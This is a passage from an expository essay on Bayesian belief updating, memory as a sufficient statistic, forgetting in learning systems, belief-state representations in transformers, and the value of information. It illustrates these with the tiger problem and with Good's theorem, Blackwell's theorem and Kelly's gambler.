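Radical probabilism, which grew out of Jeffrey's work, goes further. As Ngo explains it, the agent may at any time adopt any set of beliefs that obeys the rules of probability, even without a new observation, so it can change its mind just by thinking for longer. The one restriction is that each belief must eventually settle down, since a bookmaker could exploit an agent whose belief kept swinging back and forth. Abram Demski's *Radical Probabilism* presents the view as a generalisation of Bayesianism that allows Bayesian updates but does not require them.

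The change also affects information theory. Entropy remains the smallest expected loss for any set of probabilities held at one time. But the 0.39 bit value of listening depends on the agent moving to 0.85 or 0.15 when it hears the sound, which a radical probabilist has not committed to doing. Demski would expect a completed theory of this kind to include a new version of information theory among its tools.

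## Belief as a summary of the past, and what an observation adds

In the tiger problem, the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so each new sound adds to the evidence from earlier ones. Most worlds change between observations, which makes older evidence less informative. The belief update therefore needs a prediction step as well as a correction, and both follow from the model's assumptions.

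### Prediction and correction

Let h be everything the agent has observed and done up to time t. The probability that the next world state will be w′ is a sum over the states w that the world may be in now:

Pr(w′ ∣ h) = Σ Pr(w′ ∣ w, h) Pr(w ∣ h), with the sum over all w.

Because the world is Markov, the next state depends only on the present one and on the action, so the first factor is p(w′ ∣ w, Aₜ). The second factor is the belief Bₜ(w). The sum is therefore the predicted belief B̂ₜ₊₁(w′). When an observation o arrives, Bayes' theorem gives

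Pr(w′ ∣ h, o) = Pr(o ∣ w′, h) B̂ₜ₊₁(w′) / Pr(o ∣ h).

An observation depends only on the world state at that moment, so Pr(o ∣ w′, h) is σ(o ∣ w′), which gives the correction formula stated earlier. The only past information either step uses is the previous belief and the last action.

In his own derivation, royf averages the prediction over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighting each by its probability under the policy, rather than assuming that the action is known. He can do this because an agent cannot act on information it does not have, so its action gives no further clue to the hidden state.

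Kuo, Dabney and colleagues test learning agents on a version of the tiger problem in which the tiger moves, in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025). Suppose that the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 after each listen. An agent that has heard one sound from the left has a belief of 0.85 in "left". Its prediction for the next moment is

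0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78.

If the agent hears a sound from the left again, the correction raises its belief that the tiger is there to 0.953, compared with 0.970 for a tiger that stays still. The belief never rises above 0.977, however many sounds in a row come from the left, because the tiger may have just moved. If the agent stops listening after the first sound, its belief drifts back towards 0.5, reaching 0.54 after ten steps.

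The first sound gave the agent 0.39 bit of information about where the tiger was. After the tiger has had one chance to move, the sound provides only 0.24 bit about its current position. The partner who misreported one sound in ten also left the agent with 0.24 bit, because the calculation is the same whether the report or the tiger changes sides.

### Why the belief can replace the history

A statistic is any function of the data. It is sufficient for the world state if someone who knows it would learn nothing more about the world state from the full data. The belief meets this condition almost by definition. Take all the histories that lead to the same belief b. Each of them gives the world state w the probability b(w), so an agent that remembers only b also gives w the probability b(w). Finding out which of these histories occurred would not change that number. In terms of mutual information,

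I(Wₜ; Bₜ) = I(Wₜ; O₁, …, Oₜ).

The belief is also a minimal sufficient statistic, as royf notes, so one can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. A summary that keeps all the information the history contains about the world state determines the probability of each state, and those probabilities are the belief. A sufficient summary therefore never merges two histories that lead to different beliefs.

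Ten listens in the original tiger problem can produce 1,024 sequences of sounds. The belief depends only on how many more sounds came from one side than from the other, so there are 11 possible beliefs. If the tiger can move, the order also matters. A sound from the left followed by one from the right gives a belief of 0.38 that the tiger is on the left, and the reverse order gives 0.62, because the tiger may have moved since the earlier sound.

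A summary that is sufficient for the present world state is also sufficient for planning, since the past can affect the future only through that state and the agent's later actions. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this idea to define a belief state without mentioning hidden states. A summary of a sequence is a belief state if it gives the same expected value as the whole sequence for every bounded function of the future. The definition also applies to data such as text, for which nobody can list the hidden states.

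An ideal agent therefore has no use for its old observations. It should update on new evidence and then forget it, as royf (2013) puts it in *Update Then Forget*. In his example, a poker player may have gained about 50 bits of information about the deck by the end of a hand, from the cards and from the other player's bets. Perhaps 2 or 3 of these bits concern the other player's character, such as a tendency to bluff. After the shuffle, the information about the order of the cards is useless, but what the player has learned about the opponent still matters in the next hand.

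### Memory between the past and the future

In *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future*, Fox imagines that he is on his way to a meeting and remembers copying his presentation to his laptop. His partner did not see him do it. If someone reliable told them both that he had copied the file, her prediction about the meeting would improve a great deal, while his would hardly change. Learning about the past would help her predict the future, but his memory already contains most of that information. If she then turns on the laptop and sees the file, how it got there no longer matters to either of them.

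The mutual information between past and future given the agent's memory, I(past; future ∣ Mₜ), measures how much more the agent could learn about the future from the past. A good memory keeps this small. Fox describes such a memory as separating the past from the future.

A memoryless agent reacts only to its latest observation. Fox's examples are an LED, which lights up when there is a voltage, regardless of what happened a second earlier, and a keyboard, which passes on each keystroke and keeps almost no trace of it. He first used an ordinary light bulb, but a reader pointed out that a filament's temperature is a form of memory. The opposite extreme is an agent whose memory never changes, whatever it observes, and Fox says a rock comes close to this.

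In the tiger problem, after two listens, an agent that never changes has no information about where the tiger is. A memoryless agent has 0.39 bit, all from the second sound, and would have no more after a hundred listens. A Bayesian agent has 0.60 bit and gains more as it keeps listening.

An agent's memory also affects what other people can predict. If the agent has no memory, an outsider who knows the present state of the environment, Wₜ, can ignore the past. An agent with memory may act on something that has left no other trace, so the outsider also needs to know the state of its memory, Mₜ. Fox gives the example of a secret handshake. People who know it can predict what will happen next, but anyone else would have to find out about a past they cannot see.

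### How much an observation can teach

An observation can surprise an agent without teaching it anything about the world. Fox separates the two by comparing the agent with someone who already knows the world state. Both make the same observation, and the agent's surprise is greater on average. Fox calls the difference oversurprise, and it is exactly the information that a Bayesian update gains:

I(Wₜ; Mₜ) − I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁) ≤ E[−log₂ Pr(Oₜ ∣ Mₜ₋₁)] − E[−log₂ Pr(Oₜ ∣ Wₜ)].

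The two sides are equal for a Bayesian update, and no other update can gain more. The proof has three steps:

1. The old memory and the new observation together contain I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ) = I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁) + I(Wₜ; Oₜ ∣ Mₜ₋₁) bits about the world. This is the chain rule for mutual information.
2. Mutual information is symmetric, so the last term equals H(Oₜ ∣ Mₜ₋₁) − H(Oₜ ∣ Wₜ, Mₜ₋₁). The observation depends only on the world state, so knowing the agent's memory as well does not help to predict it, and the second entropy is H(Oₜ ∣ Wₜ). Entropy is average surprise, so this difference is the right-hand side of the formula.
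3. The agent makes its new memory from the old memory and the observation. By the data processing inequality, I(Wₜ; Mₜ) cannot exceed I(Wₜ; Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ). It reaches that limit if the new memory is a sufficient statistic, as the Bayesian belief is.

For example, an agent that has heard the tiger on the left expects the next sound to come from the left with probability 0.745, so its expected surprise is 0.82 bit. Someone who knows where the tiger is has an expected surprise of 0.61 bit, because the sound is wrong 15% of the time. The second listen therefore adds 0.21 bit, the difference between the 0.39 and 0.60 bit above.

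Fox's example uses two coins, one fair and one that lands heads with probability 0.7. The agent picks one at random, without knowing which, and tosses it. It expects heads with probability 0.6, so heads would have a surprise of 0.737 bit and tails 1.322 bits, for an average of 0.971 bit. Someone who knows which coin it is expects 1 bit of surprise from the fair coin and 0.881 bit from the loaded one, or 0.941 bit on average. The difference, 0.030 bit, is the information the toss gives about which coin it is. The rest of the 0.971 bit is about how this toss happened to land. Telling the coins apart requires 1 bit, which would take 33 tosses at this rate, but later tosses give less information about the coin on average than the first.

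The world state W includes only what bears on the future. The coin's bias belongs to W because it affects later tosses. The result of one toss has no effect on the next, so the model can treat it as chance, and someone who knows W need not know how the coin will land.

Oversurprise is an average, and a particular observation can surprise the agent less than it surprises someone who knows the world state. For example, if the coin is fair and lands heads, the agent's surprise is 0.737 bit and the informed person's is 1 bit.

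An agent with a wrong model may learn nothing from a large surprise. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the coin is fair. Its surprise per toss is on average 0.74 bits higher than that of an agent that knows the coin is fair. It never learns from this because its prior rules out a fair coin.

### Whether acting adds information

In the comments on *The Perception-Action Cycle*, Fox initially claimed that the change of belief caused by an action "never increases the amount of information". One reader objected that if you don't know where your laptop is, you can ask a friend to find it and leave it on your desk, and then you know where it is. Fox replied that asking only changes the friend's state of mind. The laptop's later position then depends on things you already knew about your friend, such as where they think your desk is.

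The hidden magnetised coin from the same discussion illustrates the issue. In the reader's version, the magnet always turns the coin heads up. In a second version, the agent picks a side at random, remembers its choice, and turns the coin to that side.

| Quantity, in bits | Always heads | Side picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's uncertainty about the coin before acting | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's uncertainty about the coin after acting | 0 | 0 |
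| Information in memory about the old position, I(Wₜ; Mₜ) | 0 | 0 |
| Information in memory about the new position, I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ) | 0 | 1 |
| Information in memory about the old position and the action, I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ) | 0 | 1 |

The agent ends up certain in both versions. In the reader's version, its certainty comes from the rule alone, which is control without information. When the agent picks the side, an outsider still has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the agent knows the side only because it remembers its choice. Its information about the coin's state has risen from 0 to 1 bit without any observation, so Fox's original claim is false in this case.

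In the later post, royf accepts that this can happen. A card sharp who stacks the deck instead of shuffling it may know more about the order of the cards afterwards than before. He therefore compares what the agent knows about the new state with what it knew about the old state and its own action together. The difference,

I(Wₜ, Aₜ; Mₜ) − I(Wₜ₊₁; Mₜ),

can never be negative, by the data processing inequality, because memory is related to the next state only through the present state and the action. For the coin whose side the agent picks, the difference is zero. The bit that was about the agent's choice is now about the coin.

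The oversurprise formula covers what the blind man learns from the echo of his cane, but there would be no echo if he hadn't tapped. An action can therefore determine how much an agent learns from its next observation, which matters whenever the agent must explore.

### When to keep the data

"Update then forget" is advice for an agent with the right model. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) points out that the belief update needs an accurate model of how the world changes and how it produces observations and rewards. A reader asked royf what happens to a card player who forgets the discarded cards and later realises that their picture of the deck was wrong. royf replied that a player who remembers the cards in play does not need the discarded ones, and that for anyone else remembering the discards would help a little. This answer deals with forgetting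 a few facts, but a mistake in the model itself is more serious.

Suppose the agent in front of the doors believes that its hearing is right 85% of the time. It hears six sounds from the left and four from the right, and the tiger has not moved. Its belief in "left" is now 0.970, the same as after two sounds from the left and none from the right, because only the difference between the counts matters. If it keeps only this number, it can no longer tell that four of the ten sounds disagreed with the other six. Those ten sounds are about seven times as likely if its hearing is right 65% of the time as they are if it is right 85% of the time, and with the worse hearing they support a belief of only 0.78. An agent that had kept its data could recalculate its belief using the lower accuracy.

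The agent could have avoided the problem by including the quality of its hearing in the hidden state from the start. It would then need to remember how many sounds came from each side, whereas the simpler agent needs only the difference between the two counts. Which statistic is sufficient therefore depends on the model. The full history is sufficient under any model, and this is the best argument for keeping at least some raw data if the agent may later revise its model.

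Another objection is that a belief can take more memory than the observations it summarizes. A world of 20 switches, each on or off, has about a million possible states, so an explicit belief is a list of about a million probabilities. A record of 1,000 yes-or-no observations takes only 1,000 bits. A reader of *Update Then Forget* called it wasteful to store a probability for every world state, and thought an agent should instead store a somewhat compressed version of what it has sensed.

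The belief can be a minimal summary even when a list of its probabilities takes more memory than the history. The theorem that the belief is minimal concerns how many different histories a summary has to distinguish, and the belief never distinguishes more of them than the history itself does. The theorem does not limit the memory needed to list the probabilities. An agent can store the same belief as the history and the update rule, which often takes less memory, but it then has to recalculate the probabilities whenever it needs them. A machine with limited memory has to choose between storing the probabilities and recalculating them, or settle for an approximate belief.

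### Forgetting in learning systems

In *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025), Sanati, Lee and colleagues use "forgetting" in a different sense, to mean the loss of predictive ability rather than the deletion of old data. They reason that a learner has nothing new to learn from data that match what it already expects, so if such data change its predictions in a consistent direction, it must be losing something it knew.

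Their test lets the learner generate its own data. It makes predictions, draws k imaginary results from them and trains on those results as if they were real. Let q be its predictions about the future before this training, and q* the average of its predictions afterwards, over all the results it might have imagined. Its propensity to forget is the divergence between them:

Γₖ = D(q ‖ q*).

The measure D can be KL divergence or another suitable measure of distance. If Γₖ is zero, the learner is self-consistent.

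Imaginary observations, drawn from a Bayesian agent's own expectations, leave its belief unchanged on average. For example, an agent with a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left would move to 0.970 after an imaginary sound from the left and to 0.5 after one from the right. Weighted by the probability of each sound, these average to 0.85. A learner that moved to 0.99 instead of 0.970 would average 0.865, so it would become more confident just by training on its own expectations.

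Sanati and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that an exact Bayesian learner always has Γₖ = 0. Each real observation still changes the learner's parameters, so parameter changes are not a reliable sign of forgetting. An agent that deletes each observation after a Bayesian update does not forget in this sense. A low score does not show that a system has learned anything, because a rock, whose predictions never change, also scores zero.

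In their experiments, every neural network had some propensity to forget. This was true in regression, classification and generative modelling, even when the data always came from the same source. When a classifier moved on to a new task, its measured propensity to forget rose abruptly. They also trained a deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement learning system that estimates the value of each action, to balance a pole on a cart. Over ten training runs, its measured propensity to forget rose and fell with the errors in its value estimates.

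In a regression task, a network trained most efficiently with momentum set to 0.9, and it forgot more at that setting than at lower ones. Momentum controls how much past updates carry over into the next one. Sanati and colleagues conclude that approximate learners can benefit from forgetting. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the theorem, because momentum affects more than forgetting and they measure efficiency by how quickly the training error falls.

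### Beliefs inside trained networks

A neural network that predicts well may have to compute something like a belief, even though nobody programs Bayes' theorem into it. The clearest tests use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and learns to predict the next one. At each position it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer reads and adds to. To test for a belief, researchers generate sequences from a small hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without actions. They calculate the correct belief after each token and check whether a linear formula can recover it from the activations. They measure the recovery with R², which is 1 if the recovery is perfect and about 0 if the activations don't help.

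In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. The same pattern appeared in two of the 64 dimensions of the network's activations. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled which beliefs were matched to which sequences.

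Mess3 can't show whether a network represents the belief or only its prediction for the next token, because the two contain the same information in that process. A second experiment therefore used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two were equal. This process has 36 different beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between beliefs matched the distances between the network's activations with an R² of 0.95, while distances between next-token predictions gave only 0.31. The network therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that affect only later predictions. It spread this information over several layers, none of which contained the whole belief.

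Shai and colleagues did not test how the network carries out the update. Bayes' theorem works through a sequence one step at a time, but a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what it does instead in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). In a one-layer transformer, the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each past token. The further back the token is, the smaller the correction. In one version of Mess3, each correction shrinks to 55% of its size with every further step back.

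Adding corrections only approximates Bayes' theorem. In the original tiger problem, one sound from the left raises the belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, a correction of 0.35. Adding that correction twice would give 1.2, which is not a valid probability, whereas Bayes' theorem gives 0.970 after two such sounds. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations just after attention formed a different fractal from the correct one, as their formula predicted. The rest of the layer then turned this fractal into a close match with the correct beliefs.

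Networks also seem to reduce the size of a full belief by splitting it into parts. If a world consists of separate parts that the observations do not link, an agent can keep a small belief about each part instead of one large belief about all combinations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, combined five hidden processes into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the parts. A joint belief would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate beliefs in only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. They then replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the parts and makes separate beliefs less accurate. The networks still began with about 10 dimensions, and added more later in training if the noise was strong.

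The same holds when the parts influence one another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the recorded behaviour of two simple agents that respond to each other's actions. If each agent has three memory states and three actions, a joint belief about them needs 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 10. The transformer represented a separate belief about each agent, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, the transformer's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This is evidence that the transformer uses these beliefs to predict, though the method did not work for every process they tried.

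All these networks had trained on the process they were predicting. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary language models do the same with a process that first appears in a prompt. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear formula recovered the correct belief with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Inserting a different belief into the later layers shifted the predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random one did not.

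These results need some caution because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. The models also predicted less well than their internal beliefs would allow. The largest of the six typically did about as well as a simple rule that uses only the last three to five letters. A linear formula could recover much of the belief even when the letters had no long-range structure, so a high R² partly reflects how easily such a formula finds patterns in thousands of activations.

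*Recurrent Networks, Hidden States and Beliefs in Partially Observable Environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) studies agents that learn from reward, using networks trained to estimate the value of actions. It finds that during training, the mutual information between the networks' memory and the correct belief rose for the parts of the world that mattered for reward and fell for the other parts. The networks moved towards a summary that is sufficient for acting, which can be smaller than the full belief.

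Recovering a belief from an agent's memory does not show that the memory is a compact summary, because one could also recover the belief from the complete history. So Kuo and colleagues checked both directions, from memory to belief and from belief to memory. Agents that learned from reward alone could act almost optimally without passing this test. Agents that also learned to predict their next observation and reward came closer to the correct beliefs. In one task, a slot machine has eleven arms. One of the first ten is good, and the eleventh pays little but reveals which one. Only the agents that learned to predict found the best policy. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that estimates based on the memories of agents without Bayesian training were overconfident.

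Even an accurate belief may not be the most useful input to a policy. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares several encodings of the same belief on eight tasks. The encodings from which the belief could be reconstructed most accurately did not always earn the most reward. Training an encoding for a particular task helped a great deal when the encoding kept what the decision depended on, but did harm when it discarded the uncertainty that would have led the agent to seek more information.

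## When information makes a better plan

The value of information is the amount by which an agent's expected reward rises if it may observe something before it acts. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines it as a difference between two expected rewards. In the notation used so far, the value of an observation O is

Σ Pr(o) maxₐ E[R(W, a) ∣ o] − maxₐ E[R(W, a)], with the sum over all possible observations o.

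In the term to the left of the minus sign, the agent picks its best action after seeing o, while in the term to the right it has to pick without seeing anything. The letter a can stand for a single action or a whole plan.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Someone who bets on a horse could use the probability that it wins given the name of its jockey, or the probability given everything known about the race. If both calculations are correct, it is not obvious what makes the second a better guide. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof that a free observation never lowers the expected reward of a Bayesian agent that will use it. The proof has three steps:

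1. Let a₀ be the best action for an agent that makes no observation.
2. After seeing o, the agent can still choose a₀, so its best action is at least as good: maxₐ E[R(W, a) ∣ o] ≥ E[R(W, a₀) ∣ o].
3. Average both sides over all possible observations. A Bayesian agent's later beliefs average to its present belief, so the right-hand side becomes E[R(W, a₀)], the expected reward without the observation.

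Observing before acting raises the expected reward unless one action is best after every possible observation. I. J. Good applied the same argument to evidence an agent already has on record. Looking something up is also an observation, so consulting the record is worthwhile as long as it uses almost no resources.

Others had found versions of the theorem before Good. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and to Leonard Savage in 1954. Frank Ramsey had also proved it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published in 1990, sixty years after his death.

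### What listening is worth

Good's theorem does not give the size of the gain, which depends on the decision. Consider a one-off version of the tiger problem in which the agent may also walk away for a reward of 0. If it believes with probability b that a door is safe, the expected reward for opening that door is

10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100.

The expected reward is positive only if b is above 0.909. After one listen, b is 0.85 and the expected reward is −6.5, so the agent walks away whichever side the sound comes from. It would also have walked away if it had not listened, so the 0.39 bit of information it gained does not increase its expected reward.

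After two listens, the agent opens a door only if both sounds came from the same side. Both are right with probability 0.7225 and both are wrong with probability 0.0225, so the expected reward is

10 × 0.7225 − 100 × 0.0225 = 4.975.

The two listens provide 0.60 bit and cost 2, which leaves 2.975. The result is quite different if the agent has to open a door:

| Observation | Information about the tiger | Expected reward if it must open a door | Expected reward if it may walk away |
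|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | −45 | 0 |
| One listen | 0.39 bit | −6.5 | 0 |
| Two listens | 0.60 bit | −6.5 | 4.975 |

(The rewards leave out the cost of listening.)

When the agent must open a door, one listen is worth 38.5 and a second adds no value. If the second sound agrees with the first, the agent opens the door it would have opened anyway. If it disagrees, the belief returns to 0.5 and neither door is better. In a similar exercise by Liang, the agent guesses which of two equally probable states is true. Another exercise, based on a 1991 paper by Meyer, shows that the second observation becomes useful again if it is biased towards agreeing with the first. Disagreement is then rarer, but it is strong enough evidence to change the agent's guess.

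An agent that can walk away or listen as often as it likes can do better than 2.975. Its best plan is to listen until one side leads by three sounds, then open the other door. This takes 4.24 listens on average and gains 9.40 from the door, for a net reward of 5.16. The agent never walks away under this plan. It stops at a lead of three because a contradicting sound would leave its belief at 0.970, still above 0.909. An agent that valued each listen separately would never start, because the first listen is worthless alone.

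### Why a little information can be worthless

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Free information never does harm, so unless it is useless, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* notes that the conditions do not seem very strong at first, although Radner and Stiglitz themselves gave examples that violate them.

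*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives an informal explanation. If only finitely many actions are worth considering, each is best over a whole region of beliefs. When an agent's belief lies inside such a region, an observation that hardly moves the belief will not change the agent's action. In the tiger problem, walking away is best for every belief between 0.091 and 0.909. If the agent may listen only once, more accurate hearing does not raise the expected reward until it is right 90.9% of the time, when one listen provides 0.56 bit of information. Beyond that point, each percentage point of accuracy adds 1.1 to the expected reward.

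The result depends on how one measures the quantity of information, as Radner and Stiglitz pointed out. Suppose the agent has a camera instead of hearing. In 35% of cases the camera shows where the tiger is, and otherwise it shows nothing. It provides 0.35 bit, slightly less than one listen, but it is worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 to an agent that may walk away. Even a camera that works 1% of the time, and so provides only 0.01 bit, is worth 0.1, because the agent becomes certain of the tiger's location when the camera works.

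*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value, regardless of the agent's preferences. The condition concerns only how the observations depend on the world.

### Blackwell's theorem

The camera is better than one listen for an agent that may walk away. For an agent that must open a door, it is much worse, because 65% of the time the agent has to choose at random. The agent's expected reward with the camera is 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 45 = −25.75, compared with −6.5 after one listen. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions under which one source of observations is at least as good as another for every decision.

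Source Y is a garbling of source X if someone who knows only what X shows about the world could produce observations with the same probabilities as Y's in every world state. For example, the partner who misreports one sound in ten provides a garbling of what the partner heard. Blackwell's theorem is that X is at least as good as Y for every prior and every reward function if and only if Y is a garbling of X.

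One direction is easy to prove. If Y is a garbling of X, an agent that has X can add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with Y. It therefore never needs to prefer Y. The proof of the converse in Liang's notes constructs a decision for which Y is better:

1. Suppose that Y is not a garbling of X. For any way of responding to X, list the probability of each action in each world state.
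2. These lists form a convex set, because the agent can choose at random between two ways of responding. An agent that sees Y and simply announces it has a list outside this set. Otherwise, one could produce Y from X.
3. A point outside a closed convex set can be separated from it by a flat surface. The equation of that surface has one coefficient for each action in each state. Use these coefficients as rewards.
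4. With these rewards and equal prior probabilities for all states, the agent that sees Y earns more than any agent that sees only X.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved the equivalence for two world states. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein extended it to more states, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell removed a restriction to finitely many outcomes.

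The theorem is sometimes useful in practice. Suppose that 1% of people carry a gene and 20% have a disease, and a researcher wants to know whether the two are independent or linked to a particular known degree. Blackwell's result implies that, for a given sample size, it is best to examine carriers, the rarest group, whatever decision the data will be used for.

More often, two sources cannot be ranked. Blackwell's paper ends with a test that comes out positive with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in three possible states. A much weaker test, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, is a garbling of it. If the weaker test's middle probability is changed to 0.51, it is no longer a garbling, so it is better than the first test for some decision.

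If Y is a garbling of X, the data processing inequality guarantees that X carries at least as many bits. The reverse is not true, as the camera and the listen show. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an example in which the source with more bits loses for a different reason. Imagine a robot that is in room A, B or C with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. It may read one of two sensors, each of which shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reading leads to these beliefs:

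| Reading | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 shows 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 shows 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sensor 2 shows 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Sensor 2 shows 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sensor 2 provides 0.66 bit of information about the room, and sensor 1 only 0.31 bit. If the robot earns 1 for naming its room correctly, its expected reward is 5/8 with sensor 2 and 1/2 with sensor 1. But if the robot earns nothing in room A, whatever it does, its expected reward is still 1/2 with sensor 1 but only 3/8 with sensor 2, because much of sensor 2's information is about whether the robot is in room A.

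### Kelly's gambler

For one kind of decision, bits and worth are the same. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagines a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of games while he can still bet on them. The wire sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that the teams are equally matched, that bets pay even money, and that the tip is right 85% of the time, like the hearing of the agent in the tiger problem. If the gambler always bets a fraction f of his capital on the team in the tip, the long-run growth rate of his capital, in doublings per bet, is

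G = 0.85 log₂(1 + f) + 0.15 log₂(1 − f).

This is greatest when f = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, which gives

G = 1 + 0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15 = 0.39.

Without the tip, his best choice is not to bet, so his growth rate is zero. The tip therefore raises his growth rate by 0.39 bit per bet, which is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result. His capital typically grows by 31% per bet, or about fifteenfold in ten bets. If he bet everything each time, his expected capital after ten bets would be about 200 times his starting capital, but he would have an 80% chance of being broke.

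The same holds for games with more outcomes. Kelly shows that the gambler should divide his capital among the outcomes in proportion to his belief in each. If outcome w occurs, his capital is multiplied by b(w)α(w), where b(w) is his belief and α(w) is the payout on a stake of 1. The logarithm of this is log b(w) + log α(w). The tip does not change log α(w), so the improvement is the average rise in log b(w). This rise is the fall in logarithmic loss, which equals the mutual information. The result holds even when the odds are unfair, as long as the track keeps none of the money.

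If the track keeps a share of the bets, the equality no longer holds. Opening a door in the tiger problem is like staking 100 to win 10, so a winning stake of 1 returns 1.1. With a belief of 0.85, the expected return is 0.935, which is less than the stake, so Kelly's gambler does not bet. The tip is worth nothing to him, just as one listen is worth nothing to the agent that can walk away.

The gambler must also be able to reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should then bet the whole dollar each week, and at even money a tip with 85% accuracy earns him an average of 70 cents a week. That figure has no direct connection to the 0.39 bits of information in the tip. For investors in general, *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) cites a proof by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover that side information raises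 the growth rate of wealth by at most the mutual information. Kelly's gambler reaches this limit, but other investors may not.

### A ceiling on the value of information

Bits also limit what an observation can be worth in ordinary decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observation that carries I nats about the world state raises the expected reward by at most √(I/2). *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves a version of this bound. The argument uses the total variation distance between two beliefs P and Q:

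δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|, with the sum over all world states w.

Let P be the belief before the observation, Pₒ the belief after observing o, and aₒ the best action under Pₒ.

1. Without the observation, the agent can do at least as well as aₒ does under the belief P. The gain from seeing o is therefore at most the expected reward of aₒ under Pₒ minus its expected reward under P.
2. These are averages of the same reward under two beliefs. The difference between them is largest if the reward is 1 in every state that has become more probable and 0 in every other state, and it then equals δ(Pₒ, P). The gain is therefore at most δ(Pₒ, P).
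3. Pinsker's inequality states that δ(Pₒ, P) ≤ √(D(Pₒ ‖ P)/2), with the KL divergence in nats.
4. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. The average of D(Pₒ ‖ P) over all observations is the mutual information I, so the average gain is at most √(I/2).

For rewards that don't range from 0 to 1, one multiplies the ceiling by the difference between the highest and lowest reward. In the tiger problem, that difference is 110. One listen carries 0.27 nat, so it can be worth at most 110 × √(0.27/2), or about 40. The listen is worth 38.5, close to the ceiling, if the agent must open a door. If the agent may walk away, the listen is worth nothing and the ceiling is useless. The ceiling is also useless for any observation that carries 2 nats or more, because it is then at least 1 for rewards between 0 and 1, and no observation can raise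 such a reward by more than 1.

Because of the square root, very small amounts of information can matter when an agent is undecided. Suppose an agent earns 1 for guessing a fair coin correctly and receives a tip that is right 51% of the time. The tip carries 0.0002 nat but raises the expected reward by 0.01, which is almost exactly the ceiling. The agent is on the boundary between two regions of belief, so even a slight change in belief can decide its guess.

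The bits in the formula must measure information about everything that affects the reward. *Search as Computation Allocation* points out that information about which action is best is not always enough. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better option, and the worse one always gives a reward of 0. An observation shows either that A would give 1 if it were better and B only 0.1, or the reverse, with equal probability. The observation carries no information about which option is better, but choosing the option that could give 1 raises the expected reward from 0.275 to 0.5.

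A similar ceiling applies when an observation affects many later decisions. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) derives a limit of

Rₘₐₓ √(2I) / (1 − γ)

for a POMDP in which rewards are at most Rₘₐₓ in size and γ is the discount factor. The data processing inequality extends the argument to later world states. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 20 times as high as for a single decision.

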